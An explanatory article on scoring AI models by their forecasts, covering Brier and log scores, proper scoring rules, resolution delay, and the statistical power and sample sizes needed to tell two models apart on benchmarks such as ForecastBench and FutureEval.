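# Resolution delay and statistical power when AI models are compared by their forecasts

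## Scoring AI models on questions about the future

A forecasting benchmark compares AI models by asking them for the probabilities of future events and scoring their answers once the outcomes are known. The models are mostly large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the questions cover topics such as elections, company filings and next month's inflation figure. Unlike most AI tests, a forecasting benchmark has no answer key when the models respond. This prevents some kinds of cheating but delays the results. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, and FutureEval, run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, are two large-scale forecasting benchmarks.

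### One question, from forecast to score

The simplest forecasting question is binary, meaning its outcome is either yes or no. In its spring 2026 season, Metaculus asked whether Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May 2026. Each competing AI system submitted a probability during the hour and a half that the question was open. The outcome, known only later, was yes. Scoring could begin once the question was resolved, meaning its outcome had been recorded.

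Suppose model A gives a probability of 0.8 and model B gives 0.6 on a question that resolves yes. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Model A gets (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and model B gets (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so model A gets −ln 0.8 = 0.223 and model B gets −ln 0.6 = 0.511. Lower is better under both rules, and a model's score on a set of questions is the average of its scores on each question.

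| | Brier score if yes | Brier score if no | Log score if yes | Log score if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (0.8) | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.223 | 1.609 |
| Model B (0.6) | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.511 | 0.916 |

Model A scores better if the question resolves yes, but it would have lost by a much larger margin if the question had resolved no. A model that answers 0.5 to every question gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of 0.693 on each one, whatever the outcome.

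As a wrong forecast approaches certainty, the log score grows without limit, while the Brier score never exceeds 1. A model that puts 0.99 on something that then fails to happen gets a Brier score of 0.98 and a log score of 4.6. At 0.999 the Brier score is 0.998 and the log score is 6.9. At 1 the Brier score is 1 and the log score is infinite. Anyone who uses the log score therefore needs to guard against infinite scores. On questions with numeric answers, Metaculus does so with software that rejects a forecast that puts almost no probability inside the range the question allows.

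### Why honest probabilities score best

Both rules have a property that makes them worth using: a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually holds. Call that probability *p* and the reported one *f*. With probability *p* the event happens and the Brier score is (1 − *f*)², and otherwise it is *f*². The expected score is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

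The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event, which the forecaster cannot control. The second is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when *f* equals *p*. The expected log score is −*p* ln *f* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*). Its slope in *f* is −*p*/*f* + (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*), which is zero only at *f* = *p*. The curve bends upwards everywhere, so that point is the minimum.

Suppose a model estimates the probability of an event at 0.7. If it reports 0.7, its expected Brier score under that estimate is 0.21 and its expected log score is 0.611. If it overstates its confidence and reports 0.9, the expected scores worsen to 0.25 and 0.765. Reporting 0.5 would give the same expected Brier score of 0.25.

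A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe. Many natural-looking rules don't meet this condition. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds give the example of a linear rule, under which the score is the probability the forecaster assigned to what happened. A forecaster who believes an event has a 0.7 chance of happening can expect to score 0.58 by reporting 0.7, but 0.7 by reporting 1. The linear rule therefore rewards forecasters for claiming to be certain of whichever outcome they think is more likely.

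The same post introduced the Brier Index, now the headline number on ForecastBench. The index equals (1 − √Brier score) × 100%, so perfect foresight scores 100% and a constant answer of 0.5 scores 50%. The post originally described the index as strictly proper too. A reader objected that on a single question it reduces to the linear rule, which is not strictly proper, and the Forecasting Research Institute accepted the correction. The error does not affect the rankings, because a lower average Brier score always gives a higher index.

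Strict propriety guarantees only that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. A contestant who cares only about finishing first in a large field may still benefit from exaggerating, since risky forecasts sometimes earn the top score.

### What an outcome can check

If the answers to a test appear in the text a language model was trained on, the test may measure memory. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes how this undermines tests built from questions that have already resolved. Researchers try to pick questions that resolved after a model's knowledge cut-off, the date at which its training text supposedly ends. But the stated cut-off may be wrong, and it usually reflects the main body of training data, while later rounds of training can add newer facts. A fixed set of questions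 also stops being useful for new models whose cut-offs fall after the outcomes. Developers have a financial interest in good scores as well.

A live comparison avoids these problems by using questions whose outcomes nobody knows when the models answer. A model's training ends before its release, so its training data cannot include the outcome of an event that happens after release. A model with a search tool cannot look up the outcome either, as long as it answers before the event.

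The argument holds only if the event itself is still undecided. A future resolution date is not enough, because a question may formally resolve in June on something that newspapers reported in March, and the training data of a model released in April could include those reports. The model must also stay fixed, since a version with further training counts as a new model with a later cut-off. In pastcasting, a model forecasts questions that have already resolved, and its research is limited to material from before the outcome. This gives faster results but no longer guarantees that the model has not already learned the outcome.

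Scoring against outcomes also prevents persuasive writing from affecting the result. Much evaluation of chatbots relies on people who read two answers and pick the one they prefer, and they can prefer a fluent, confident answer that is wrong. Both scoring formulas use only the probability and the outcome, so a forecast of 0.9 gets the same score however well it is argued.

Somebody still has to judge whether the facts meet a question's criteria. This is not always possible, and Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring 2026 season. The original ForecastBench design also relied on opinion for questions from prediction markets. While a question remained open, Karger and colleagues scored models against the crowd's latest forecast, then replaced that provisional score when the outcome was known. The crowd's forecast can be wrong, although a model cannot persuade the crowd to change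 it.

### Horizon and resolution delay

The horizon of a question is the time from the forecast to the date the question is about. The resolution delay is the time from the forecast until the outcome is recorded.

Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, list some questions from the ForecastBench round of 28 September 2025. One asked whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 uniformed casualties by 30 September, a horizon of two days. Another asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a particular world record on 28 October, a horizon of 30 days, and a third asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.

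The resolution delay can be shorter than the horizon. The same round included a question, with a horizon of 95 days, on whether the US Centers for Disease Control would report 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu before 1 January 2026. If the agency had reported the ten-thousandth case in November, the question would have resolved to yes then, but it could not resolve to no until 1 January.

A question's resolution delay can also be longer than its horizon. Metaculus asked for the average US price of petrol in April 2026, which no agency can publish until April is over. When the spring season closed, Metaculus (2026) expected most of its questions to resolve by 8 May but warned that late ones might take until 31 May, depending on the source. The wording of a question fixes its horizon, but its resolution delay also depends on events and on how promptly somebody publishes the answer.

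### Luck, significance and power

Model A scored better than model B on the supply chain question. Its forecast may have been the better estimate, or model B's 0.6 may have been better and the outcome favored model A by chance. One outcome is not enough to tell which explanation is right. How many outcomes are needed is a statistical problem, and a coin toss illustrates the main ideas.

Somebody suspects that a coin favours heads, tosses it 100 times and gets 58 heads. A fair coin gives 50 on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 5. The p-value is the chance that a fair coin would give a number of heads at least as far from 50 as 58 is, in either direction, which is about 0.13. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. For 100 tosses, that requires at least 61 heads or at most 39, so 58 heads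 is not statistically significant.

If a coin lands heads 58 times in 100 flips, the 95% confidence interval for its chance of heads runs from about 48% to 68%. A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time. This range includes both 50% and 65%, so the result does not show that the coin is fair.

Power is the chance that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect is real. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a test requires at least 61 heads in 100 tosses to conclude that it favors heads. The test will detect the bias only about 46% of the time. Raising the power to 80%, a common target, takes about 200 tosses. If the coin lands heads 55% of the time, it takes about 800. Halving the bias roughly quadruples the number of tosses needed, which is why similar models are so hard to tell apart.

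Comparing models by their forecasts is like testing a coin for bias, with resolved questions as the tosses and the difference in forecasting skill as the bias. In Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, for example, a team of human professionals leads a team of AI systems by 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 94% of the time.

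### The two main live comparisons

ForecastBench issues 500 questions every two weeks. Half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms (Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative) and usually concern one-off events. The other half are dataset questions, which software generates by template from regularly updated series such as share prices, interest rates or counts of riots. Forecasters submit one forecast for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question, one per resolution date. In the first version, from 2024, these dates ranged from 7 days to 10 years ahead, and each round had 1,000 questions, half of which were pairs of other questions joined together.

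Models released months apart answer different rounds, and one round may be easier than another. ForecastBench therefore adjusts scores for question difficulty. For dataset questions, a statistical model jointly estimates each forecaster's skill and each question's difficulty. For market questions, the main leaderboard measures difficulty by the market's Brier score. The dataset and market scores count equally towards the overall result.

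A model appears on the ForecastBench leaderboard 50 days after its first forecasts. A preliminary leaderboard lists it once 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, which typically takes about 10 days, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026).

Entrants on the main board may use any tools and can see a recent market price for each market question. Bastani and colleagues found that forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, so a model can score well on market questions by repeating the market price.

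Dominus (2026) reports in *The Copier Line* that the rounds still had the 250-and-250 split in August 2026. The institute had planned to update the dataset questions that autumn and to add a new kind of question that asks for quantiles (points along a range of possible values) instead of a yes-or-no probability. It had also planned a new round of forecasts from superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments, whose last forecasts for the benchmark date from 2024.

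Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) describes a benchmark with three parts: a leaderboard of models that all receive the same prompt, tournaments for bots (forecasting programs that outside developers build on top of models), and human forecasts for comparison. The main tournament runs three times a year, with 300 to 500 questions a season. A side contest called MiniBench has about 60 questions over two weeks, which are written and resolved automatically. Metaculus expects its results to be somewhat noisier.

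In the spring 2026 season, 56% of the questions were binary, and the rest asked for a number or a choice among several options. When a question resolves yes, Metaculus calculates the head-to-head score between two forecasters as 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For models A and B above, the score is 100 × ln(0.8/0.6), or 28.8 points, which is 100 times the difference between their log scores. The seasons follow the calendar of the Metaculus Cup, a tournament for human forecasters. Metaculus (2026) lists an autumn Cup that runs from 28 August 2026 to 1 January 2027.

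Four months is a long time in AI development. In the spring 2026 season, bots ran on GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, successive versions from a single developer. Because outcomes come late and depend heavily on luck, and developers keep replacing their models, two models may both be out of date before anyone can collect enough outcomes to tell which forecasts better.

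## The score difference between two models on one question

Each resolved question gives one paired score difference, which is model A's score minus model B's. Lower scores are better, so a negative difference favours model A. How quickly we can tell which model is better depends on the expected size of these differences (the signal) and how much they vary by chance (the noise). Both have short formulas for yes-or-no questions.

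### Signal and noise

Suppose an event has a true probability *q*, model A forecasts *p* and model B forecasts *r*. Nobody knows *q* for a real question, but the algebra shows what matters. Let *x* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The difference in Brier scores is

(*p* − *x*)² − (*r* − *x*)² = *p*² − *r*² − 2*x*(*p* − *r*).

Only the last term depends on the outcome. The average value of *x* is *q*, so the expected difference is

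*p*² − *r*² − 2*q*(*p* − *r*) = (*p* − *q*)² − (*r* − *q*)².

The model whose forecast lies closer to *q* therefore has the better expected score. The variance of *x* is *q*(1 − *q*), and the formula multiplies *x* by 2(*p* − *r*), so the variance of the difference is

4*q*(1 − *q*)(*p* − *r*)².

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) prove this in *Foresight Arena* for a model competing against a market price, and the result also holds when a second model replaces the price. The noise is the square root of the variance.

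The log score works the same way. The difference is ln(*r*/*p*) if the event happens and ln((1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*)) if it doesn't. Its expected value weights those two numbers by *q* and 1 − *q*. The distance between them is the difference in log-odds, where the log-odds of *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so the variance is

*q*(1 − *q*) × (log-odds of *p* − log-odds of *r*)².

Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) show in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* that, under any scoring rule, the score difference between two models on a binary question can take only two values. Its variance is *q*(1 − *q*) times the squared distance between those values.

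The table applies the formulas to forecasts of 0.8 from model A and 0.6 from model B.

| True probability | Brier signal | Brier noise | Log signal | Log noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.040 | 0.160 | −0.092 | 0.392 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.183 | +0.007 | 0.449 |
| 0.6 | +0.040 | 0.196 | +0.105 | 0.481 |

In the top row, model A is exactly right and model B is off by 20 percentage points. That is a big error, yet the noise is about four times the signal under either scoring rule. Noise this large can leave the worse forecaster ahead even after a whole tournament. A simulation in the Metaculus Journal compared a forecaster who always knew the true probability with one who missed it by 6.5 percentage points on average. Over 50 questions, the worse forecaster got the better average log score about 24% of the time.

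In the middle row, where the true probability is 0.7, the models tie under the Brier score, and model B is slightly ahead under the log score. Each rule has a break-even probability at which the two models' expected scores are equal. For the Brier score it is the midpoint of the two forecasts, here 0.7, and for the log score it is about 0.707. Under both rules, the signal divided by the noise equals the distance from *q* to the break-even point, divided by √(*q*(1 − *q*)). For a fixed pair of forecasts, the choice of rule affects this ratio only by changing the break-even point.

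If the true probability lies between the two break-even points, the scoring rules rank the two models differently, and more data won't change that. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (Wheatcroft, 2019) makes the general point that proper scores often disagree in how they rank two imperfect forecasts.

### Variation from question to question

The variance formulas hold *q*, *p* and *r* fixed. On a benchmark all three change from one question to the next, and the expected difference changes with them. For a question picked at random, the variance of the Brier difference has two parts:

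average of 4*q*(1 − *q*)(*p* − *r*)² + variance of [(*p* − *q*)² − (*r* − *q*)²].

The standard error in Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's paper includes only the first part, which is correct if the aim is to learn which model was better on those particular questions. Lai, Gross and Shen (2011) build their confidence intervals in *Evaluating probability forecasts* for that same quantity. But the skill gap is an average over an unlimited supply of similar questions, and a benchmark may by chance include too many that favor model A. The second part accounts for this.

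The variance of the score difference has two parts. The first comes from chance in how questions resolve, and the second comes from variation across questions in the expected Brier score difference. The second can be as large as the first. Suppose two models give identical forecasts on nine questions out of ten. On the tenth, model A finds a decisive news article and gives the correct probability, 0.95, while model B misses the article and says 0.5. Averaged over all questions, the skill gap is 0.020 in model A's favour. The first part of the variance averages 0.0038 per question, and the second part is 0.0037. Anyone who planned the comparison using only the first part would collect about half the questions needed.

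The omission matters more for planning than for analysis. Before the scores are in, the planner has to guess the standard deviation of the paired differences. Afterwards, the observed standard deviation automatically includes both parts. Even then, no one can estimate *q*(1 − *q*) for a single question from its single outcome because, as Lai and colleagues point out, substituting the outcome for *q* always gives zero. They suggest either using the largest possible value, 1/4, which makes the interval too wide but safe, or grouping questions of similar risk and estimating the variance within each group.

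### Why the models should answer the same questions

Comparing two models by their separate average scores and margins of error wastes most of the information. Suppose an upset happens that model A put at 5% and model B at 8%. Their Brier scores are 0.9025 and 0.8464, poor scores that raise both averages and widen both margins of error. The paired difference is only 0.0561, because subtraction removes most of the surprise's effect on the two scores.

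Asking both models the same questions helps more when their scores are more strongly correlated. If the scores have the same variance and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the paired difference is 1 − ρ times what it would be if the models had answered separate sets of questions. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) gives a correlation of 0.91 for one pair of systems. With that correlation, separate question sets would have to be 11 times as large to give the same precision. Both systems ran the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, inside different research software, so scores from different models would probably correlate less. A correlation of 0.5 would still halve the number of questions needed.

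FutureSearch, a forecasting company, tests its systems on questions that have already resolved. Its score pools Brier scores with a similar measure for numeric questions. On 1,810 shared questions, its system led the best single-model agent in its table by 0.010, with a 95% interval of about ±0.003. That interval implies that the score difference on one question has a standard deviation of roughly 0.065, more than six times the lead.

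Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe the bootstrap, a common way to test a paired difference, in *AIA Forecaster*. They subtract the overall mean from the difference on each question, so that the adjusted differences average zero, as if the two systems were equally good. They then draw 10,000 random samples from the adjusted differences, with repeats allowed, and count how often a sample's mean is as large as the real one. They note that this test can detect a forecaster who is always 1% closer to the outcome than a rival, an advantage that would be hard to detect from separate intervals for the two forecasters.

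Their example makes the method look better than it is, because real models don't differ like that. If model A's forecast is higher than model B's, A scores better when the answer is yes and B scores better when it is no, so being closer every time would require knowing the outcomes. The bootstrap also treats each forecast as fixed, although a language model may give a different probability on another run. Alur and colleagues examine that instability separately.

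Pairing has become normal practice in forecasting research. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) uses 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, compares each pair of models only on questions that both answered, and bootstraps the difference in their Brier scores. Pairing is less consistent in ordinary AI benchmarks. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that common power calculators assume unpaired comparisons, even though the models on a leaderboard usually answer the same prompts. Even with a proper paired test, 11 of the 40 pairwise rankings it checked on one well-known leaderboard had less than 80% power.

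### Why counting wins doesn't work

Counting how many questions each model wins favors overconfident forecasts. If events have a true probability of 0.8, a model that always forecasts 1 beats a model that always forecasts 0.8 on 80% of questions, but its expected Brier score is worse, at 0.20 against 0.16.

A forecaster can score better on most questions and still have the worse average. Alur and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 model scored better than superforecasters on 64% of one set of market questions, but its average Brier score was worse, at 0.110 against 0.074 (p = 0.03). Its average losing margin must therefore have been at least 1.8 times its average winning margin. FutureSearch found a milder case when it ran Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort in the two kinds of research software. The version with the worse average was ahead on 51% of questions, but its bad misses were larger.

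### Forecasts of 3% and 0.3%

The two scoring rules behave very differently on unlikely events, which many forecasting questions concern. Suppose model A gives a probability of 3% on every question in a set and model B gives 0.3%. When an event doesn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.0009 and 0.000009, which would look almost the same on a leaderboard. But the probabilities differ by a factor of ten, and it would matter a great deal to an insurer which one was right.

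The estimated number of questions needed to separate the models is (2.487 × noise / signal)². The 2.487 is the sum of 1.645, which limits false alarms to 5% in a one-sided test (one that looks only for an advantage to a particular model), and 0.842, which gives 80% power. If the true probability is 3%, the Brier signal is 0.00073 and the noise is 0.0092, so the comparison needs about 990 questions.

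| True probability | Better model | Questions needed, Brier | Questions needed, log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | A | about 990 | about 540 |
| 0.3% | B | about 100 | about 240 |

The break-even points, 1.65% for the Brier score and 1.18% for the log score, explain the pattern. A true rate of 3% is further from the log score's break-even point, so model A's advantage is easier to detect with the log score. A true rate of 0.3% is further from the Brier score's break-even point, so the difference between the models is easier to detect with the Brier score.

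The bottom row of the table is too optimistic because it relies on the normal approximation, which treats the average difference as if it followed a bell curve. In 100 questions with a true rate of 0.3%, the expected number of events is 0.3, and there is a 74% chance of none. If none happens, every paired difference is the same number, so the estimated noise is zero, every bootstrap sample has the same mean, and model B appears to have won with complete certainty. But if the true rate were 1.65%, where the models tie under the Brier score, 100 questions would still have no events 19% of the time, so a test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time would give them 19% of the time.

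Using exact probabilities for the number of events fixes this. Under the Brier score, a test that picks model B if at most one event occurs in 286 questions keeps false alarms below 5% and has 79% power. Under the log score, the equivalent test picks model B if at most two events occur in 533 questions, and it has 78% power. The Brier score still requires fewer questions, but both question counts are more than double those in the table.

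Serafini and colleagues faced this problem with earthquakes, which are rare in any one place and period. They compared forecast probabilities of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 3,000 across 10,000 map cells, using exact intervals for the number of cells with an earthquake. When the higher forecast was true, they identified it 30% of the time with the log score and 21% with the Brier score. When the lower one was true, they identified it about 15% of the time with either score. The 30% and 21% differ because the log score favoured the higher forecast when at least 12 cells had an earthquake, and the Brier score only when at least 13 did.

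So far every question has had the same pair of forecasts. A real benchmark mixes rare-event questions with many others, and the Brier score gives the rare-event questions very little weight. If one model forecasts 3% and the other 0.3%, the difference between their Brier scores changes by 0.054 depending on whether the event happens, the same as if they had forecast 50% and 52.7%. Under the log score, the change is 2.33 for the first pair and 0.11 for the second. If the comparison is meant to measure skill at judging rare events, an average Brier score over a mixed set of questions will mostly fail to reflect it.

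*The problem with the Brier score* goes further and concludes that the Brier score cannot be trusted to pick the better forecast. If an event has a true probability of 10%, a forecast of 0 gets a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 25%, because it is closer in absolute terms. Under the log score, the forecast of 0 gets an infinite penalty the first time such an event happens. The paper's conclusion is too strong, because which forecast is better depends on how it will be used. Someone who only needs to avoid large absolute errors may reasonably prefer 0 to 25%, but someone deciding whether to keep a fire extinguisher should prefer 25%, because a forecast of 0 implies that they don't need one.

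### When the log score gives the most powerful test

A theoretical argument for the log score is that the difference between two models' scores is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. If model A gave a probability of 0.8 to what happened and model B gave 0.6, the outcome was 0.8/0.6 = 1.33 times as likely according to model A, and the natural logarithm of that ratio, 0.288, is the difference between their log scores. Over many independent questions, the ratios multiply and their logarithms add, so the total log-score difference measures how much better one model's probabilities account for all the outcomes.

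By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the likelihood-ratio test has the most power of any test with the same false-alarm rate for choosing between two fully specified hypotheses. So if one of the two models gives exactly the true probabilities, and the only question is which, no test with the same false-alarm rate has more power than one that compares the difference in their log scores with a suitable cut-off.

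Assuming that one model is exactly right greatly reduces the number of questions needed. In the rare-event example, if the true rate must be either 3% or 0.3%, 99 questions are enough. Choosing 3% when at least two events occur gives 80% power and a false-alarm rate under 4%. Without that assumption, testing which forecast was closer to the true rate took about 540 questions when that rate was 3%. The Brier score would support the same 99-question test. Each model gives the same forecast on every question, so the Brier and log score totals both depend only on the number of events. The log score has an advantage when forecasts vary across questions, because it gives each outcome the right weight.

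Simulations in which one forecaster knows the truth support this. Wheatcroft found that the log score identified the perfect forecaster of football matches more often than the Brier score, except when there were very few matches. In *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), a statistics paper on extreme events, a test based on the log score came close to the theoretical maximum power.

The lemma doesn't apply to real models, because they are never exactly right. *Forecaster's Dilemma* compares two imperfect forecasts using 100 observations from a distribution prone to extreme values. One forecast was an equal mix of that distribution and a normal curve, and the other was the normal curve alone. The mixed forecast was clearly better, but the log score detected this less often than the continuous ranked probability score, which is the Brier score added up over every possible threshold. The lemma also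 requires a test whose false-alarm rate is exactly as stated, and *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) notes that it is unclear whether this holds when the hypothesis being tested is only that two models are equally good.

The log score also has a practical weakness, which is that one question can reverse the result of a whole comparison. Suppose model A leads by 0.02 per question over 199 questions, for a total lead of 3.98. On the 200th, it gives a probability of 0.0001 to something that happens, while model B gives 0.1. Model B gains 6.91 on that question and moves ahead. Under the Brier score, if model A led by 0.01 per question, its total lead would be 1.99. The same miss would reduce that lead by 0.19, leaving model A ahead by 1.80.

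Under the log score, one confident miss can decide the comparison, and whether that is a flaw depends on the cause of the miss. If a model assigns an event a probability of one in ten thousand and the event happens, that is strong evidence that the model's small probabilities are unreliable. But the model may have misread an ambiguous question, or somebody may have recorded the wrong outcome, and then a clerical problem decides the comparison. The miss also inflates the estimated noise, so the test may find no significant difference in either direction. It is sensible to choose the main scoring rule before seeing the outcomes and report the other alongside it. If the two disagree, the first thing to check is whether one or two questions are responsible.

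### Two models that copy the market price

Two models are hardest to compare when their forecasts barely differ. When *p* equals *r*, every paired difference is zero under either rule, so the signal and the noise are both zero. Such a question provides no evidence about which model is better, and adding more like it doesn't help.

In October 2025, GPT-4.5 was the top language model on ForecastBench's market questions, ahead of several newer models. Bastani and colleagues, writing that month, attributed this surprising result to the model copying the market prices in its prompts. It had submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median deviation from the price was half a percentage point. GPT-4.5 was released in February 2025, so the finding doesn't show that today's models also copy prices.

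Forecasts that nearly copy the market price are almost as uninformative for comparing models as exact copies. Suppose the market price is exactly right at 50%, model A copies it, and model B strays half a percentage point above or below at random. Model A's score is better by an average of 0.000025 per question, and the standard deviation of the difference is 0.005. Separating the two models at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power would take about 250,000 questions. Halving the size of model B's errors would halve the standard deviation but cut the average difference to a quarter, so even more questions would be needed.

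The usual tests can also be invalid, because the theorem of Lai and colleagues that justifies their normal approximation requires the variance of the paired differences to converge to a value above zero. *Evaluating real-time probabilistic forecasts with application to National Basketball Association outcome prediction* (2020) warns that the theorem therefore does not apply to methods with equivalent or almost equivalent forecasts. If two models both copy the market price, a small p-value may come from a handful of questions where one model's forecast differed from that price.

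Nechepurenko and Shuvalov suggest scoring only the questions on which a model clearly disagrees with the market. One reason they give is that larger disagreements shrink the standard error, but by their own formula it grows in proportion to the disagreement. The idea still has merit, because if one forecast is right, the signal grows with the square of the disagreement, faster than the noise. Dropping the questions on which the model and the market nearly agree also removes some of the variation between questions. In the earlier example with the news article, it would nearly halve the number of questions the models had to answer. When the expected difference is small compared with the noise, though, dropping these questions changes little, because they add almost nothing to either the difference or the noise.

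ForecastBench's remedy is a separate Baseline leaderboard, where models get no market prices or outside tools. On market questions there, Bastani and colleagues found that the best models were improving by 0.036 Brier points a year, compared with 0.015 on the leaderboard that supplies prices, so the differences between generations of models were more than twice as large without the prices. But the Baseline leaderboard excludes the search tools that many people now use with models, and a model that can search the web may find the market price on its own.

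## How many resolved questions separate two models

Adding questions makes the average paired difference between two models less noisy without changing the skill gap between them. With enough questions, the noise becomes small compared with the gap. A short formula gives the number of questions needed.

### The sample-size formula

Let δ be the skill gap and σ the standard deviation of the paired score difference on one question. Over *n* independent questions, the average difference has a standard error (its typical chance deviation) of σ/√*n*. A one-sided test at the 5% level declares model A better if its measured lead exceeds 1.645 standard errors. Measured leads scatter around the true lead δ in roughly a bell curve, and 80% of them exceed that threshold if δ lies 0.842 standard errors above it. The gap must therefore equal 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard errors, so δ = 2.487σ/√*n*. Solving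 for *n* gives the formula used earlier for rare events:

*n* = (2.487σ/δ)².

In general, *n* = (z_α + z_β)²σ²/δ², where z_α depends on the tolerated rate of false alarms and z_β on the power.

| Skill gap (Brier) | Questions needed if σ = 0.065 | Questions needed if σ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | about 65 | about 350 |
| 0.01 | about 260 | about 1,400 |
| 0.004 | about 1,600 | about 8,700 |
| 0.001 | about 26,000 | about 139,000 |

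Both noise levels are realistic, as the published results below show. The noisier column requires 5.3 times as many resolved questions as the quieter one, so researchers who guess the gap correctly when planning a study can still fail because they guessed σ wrongly.

A one-sided test suits someone who wants to know whether a new model beats the old one. If either model might be ahead, the test should be two-sided, and the lead has to exceed 1.96 standard errors in either direction. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* uses a two-sided test. Using a two-sided test replaces 2.487 with 2.802 and raises every count in the table by 27%. The counts below assume a one-sided test unless the text says otherwise.

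Solving the formula for the gap gives 2.487σ/√*n*, the smallest gap that a test with *n* questions has an 80% chance of detecting. For a tournament season of 300 questions, this gap is 0.009 if σ is 0.065 and 0.022 if σ is 0.15.

### Finishing ahead and being significantly ahead

The better of two forecasters will usually win a tournament with far fewer questions than it would take to prove that it is better. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments of 100 questions with true probabilities from 5% to 95%. Each contestant's forecasts missed the true probability by a fixed amount, up or down at random. A contestant with errors of 10 percentage points beat one with errors of 15 points in 78% of the tournaments.

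A 78% chance of finishing ahead in a 100-question tournament means the true gap is 0.77 standard errors. The gap must be 2.487 standard errors to be detected reliably, so the tournament would need about ten times as many questions, or roughly 1,000. With 100 questions, the better contestant would be significantly ahead about 19% of the time.

Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* simulated 50-question tournaments in which a forecaster who missed the true probability by 6.5 points on average beat a perfect one 24% of the time. By the same conversion, detecting the perfect forecaster's advantage would take about 600 questions. The simulation also ran a paired significance test on every tournament. Even with 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, the test found a significant result less than half the time.

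When a short tournament produces a significant result, the measured lead is larger than the true gap. In Aldous's example the true gap is 0.77 standard errors, but a lead must reach 1.645 standard errors to be significant, so any significant lead for the better contestant would be at least twice the true gap. A follow-up planned from that lead would include less than a quarter of the questions needed.

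### Foresight Arena's power analysis

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov made a similar calculation for Foresight Arena, a benchmark that scores AI agents against Polymarket prices. The skill gap here is an agent's edge over the market, which is the market's Brier score minus the agent's. They find that detecting an edge of 0.02 takes 348 predictions, or 50 rounds of seven markets each, and detecting an edge of 0.01 takes 1,392 predictions, or 199 rounds.

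These numbers match the right-hand column of the table above because Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's assumptions imply σ = 0.15. They set the true probability at 50% and have the agent disagree with the market by 15 percentage points on every question, so the variance formula from the previous section gives σ = 2 × 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.15. They keep the disagreement at 15 points for every edge from 0.005 to 0.10.

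If the market misses the true probability by *m* and the agent's forecast lies a distance *d* from the price in the direction of the truth, the agent's edge is *m*² − (*m* − *d*)² = *d*(2*m* − *d*). With *d* at 0.15, an edge of 0.02 requires the market to be off by 14.2 points and the agent to be almost exactly right. At an edge of 0.01, the market is off by 10.8 points and the agent overshoots the truth by 4.2. At an edge of 0.001, the errors are 7.8 and 7.2 points, on opposite sides of the truth. Two forecasters with independent views might err this way, but an agent that starts from the market price and adjusts it is unlikely to.

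The assumption is also a problem for large edges. For an edge of 0.10, which supposedly takes only 14 predictions, the market has to be off by 41 points. If the true probability is 50%, the price would repeatedly have to be 91% or 9%.

Suppose instead that one forecaster is exactly right and the other drifts towards it. The disagreement *d* is then simply the other forecaster's error, so the gap is *d*² and the variance is 4*q*(1 − *q*)*d*², where *q* is the true probability. As the gap shrinks, the variance shrinks in proportion, and the formula becomes

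*n* = 6.18 × 4*q*(1 − *q*)/δ.

The number of questions now grows with the inverse of the gap instead of the inverse square. Halving the gap doubles the questions needed, but would quadruple them if the disagreement were fixed. The table compares the two cases for *q* = 0.5.

| Gap | Disagreement fixed at 0.15 | One forecaster exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | about 350 | about 310 |
| 0.01 | about 1,400 | about 620 |
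| 0.005 | about 5,600 | about 1,200 |
| 0.001 | about 139,000 | about 6,200 |

For a gap of 0.02 the assumption hardly matters. For a gap of 0.001 it changes the answer by a factor of 22.

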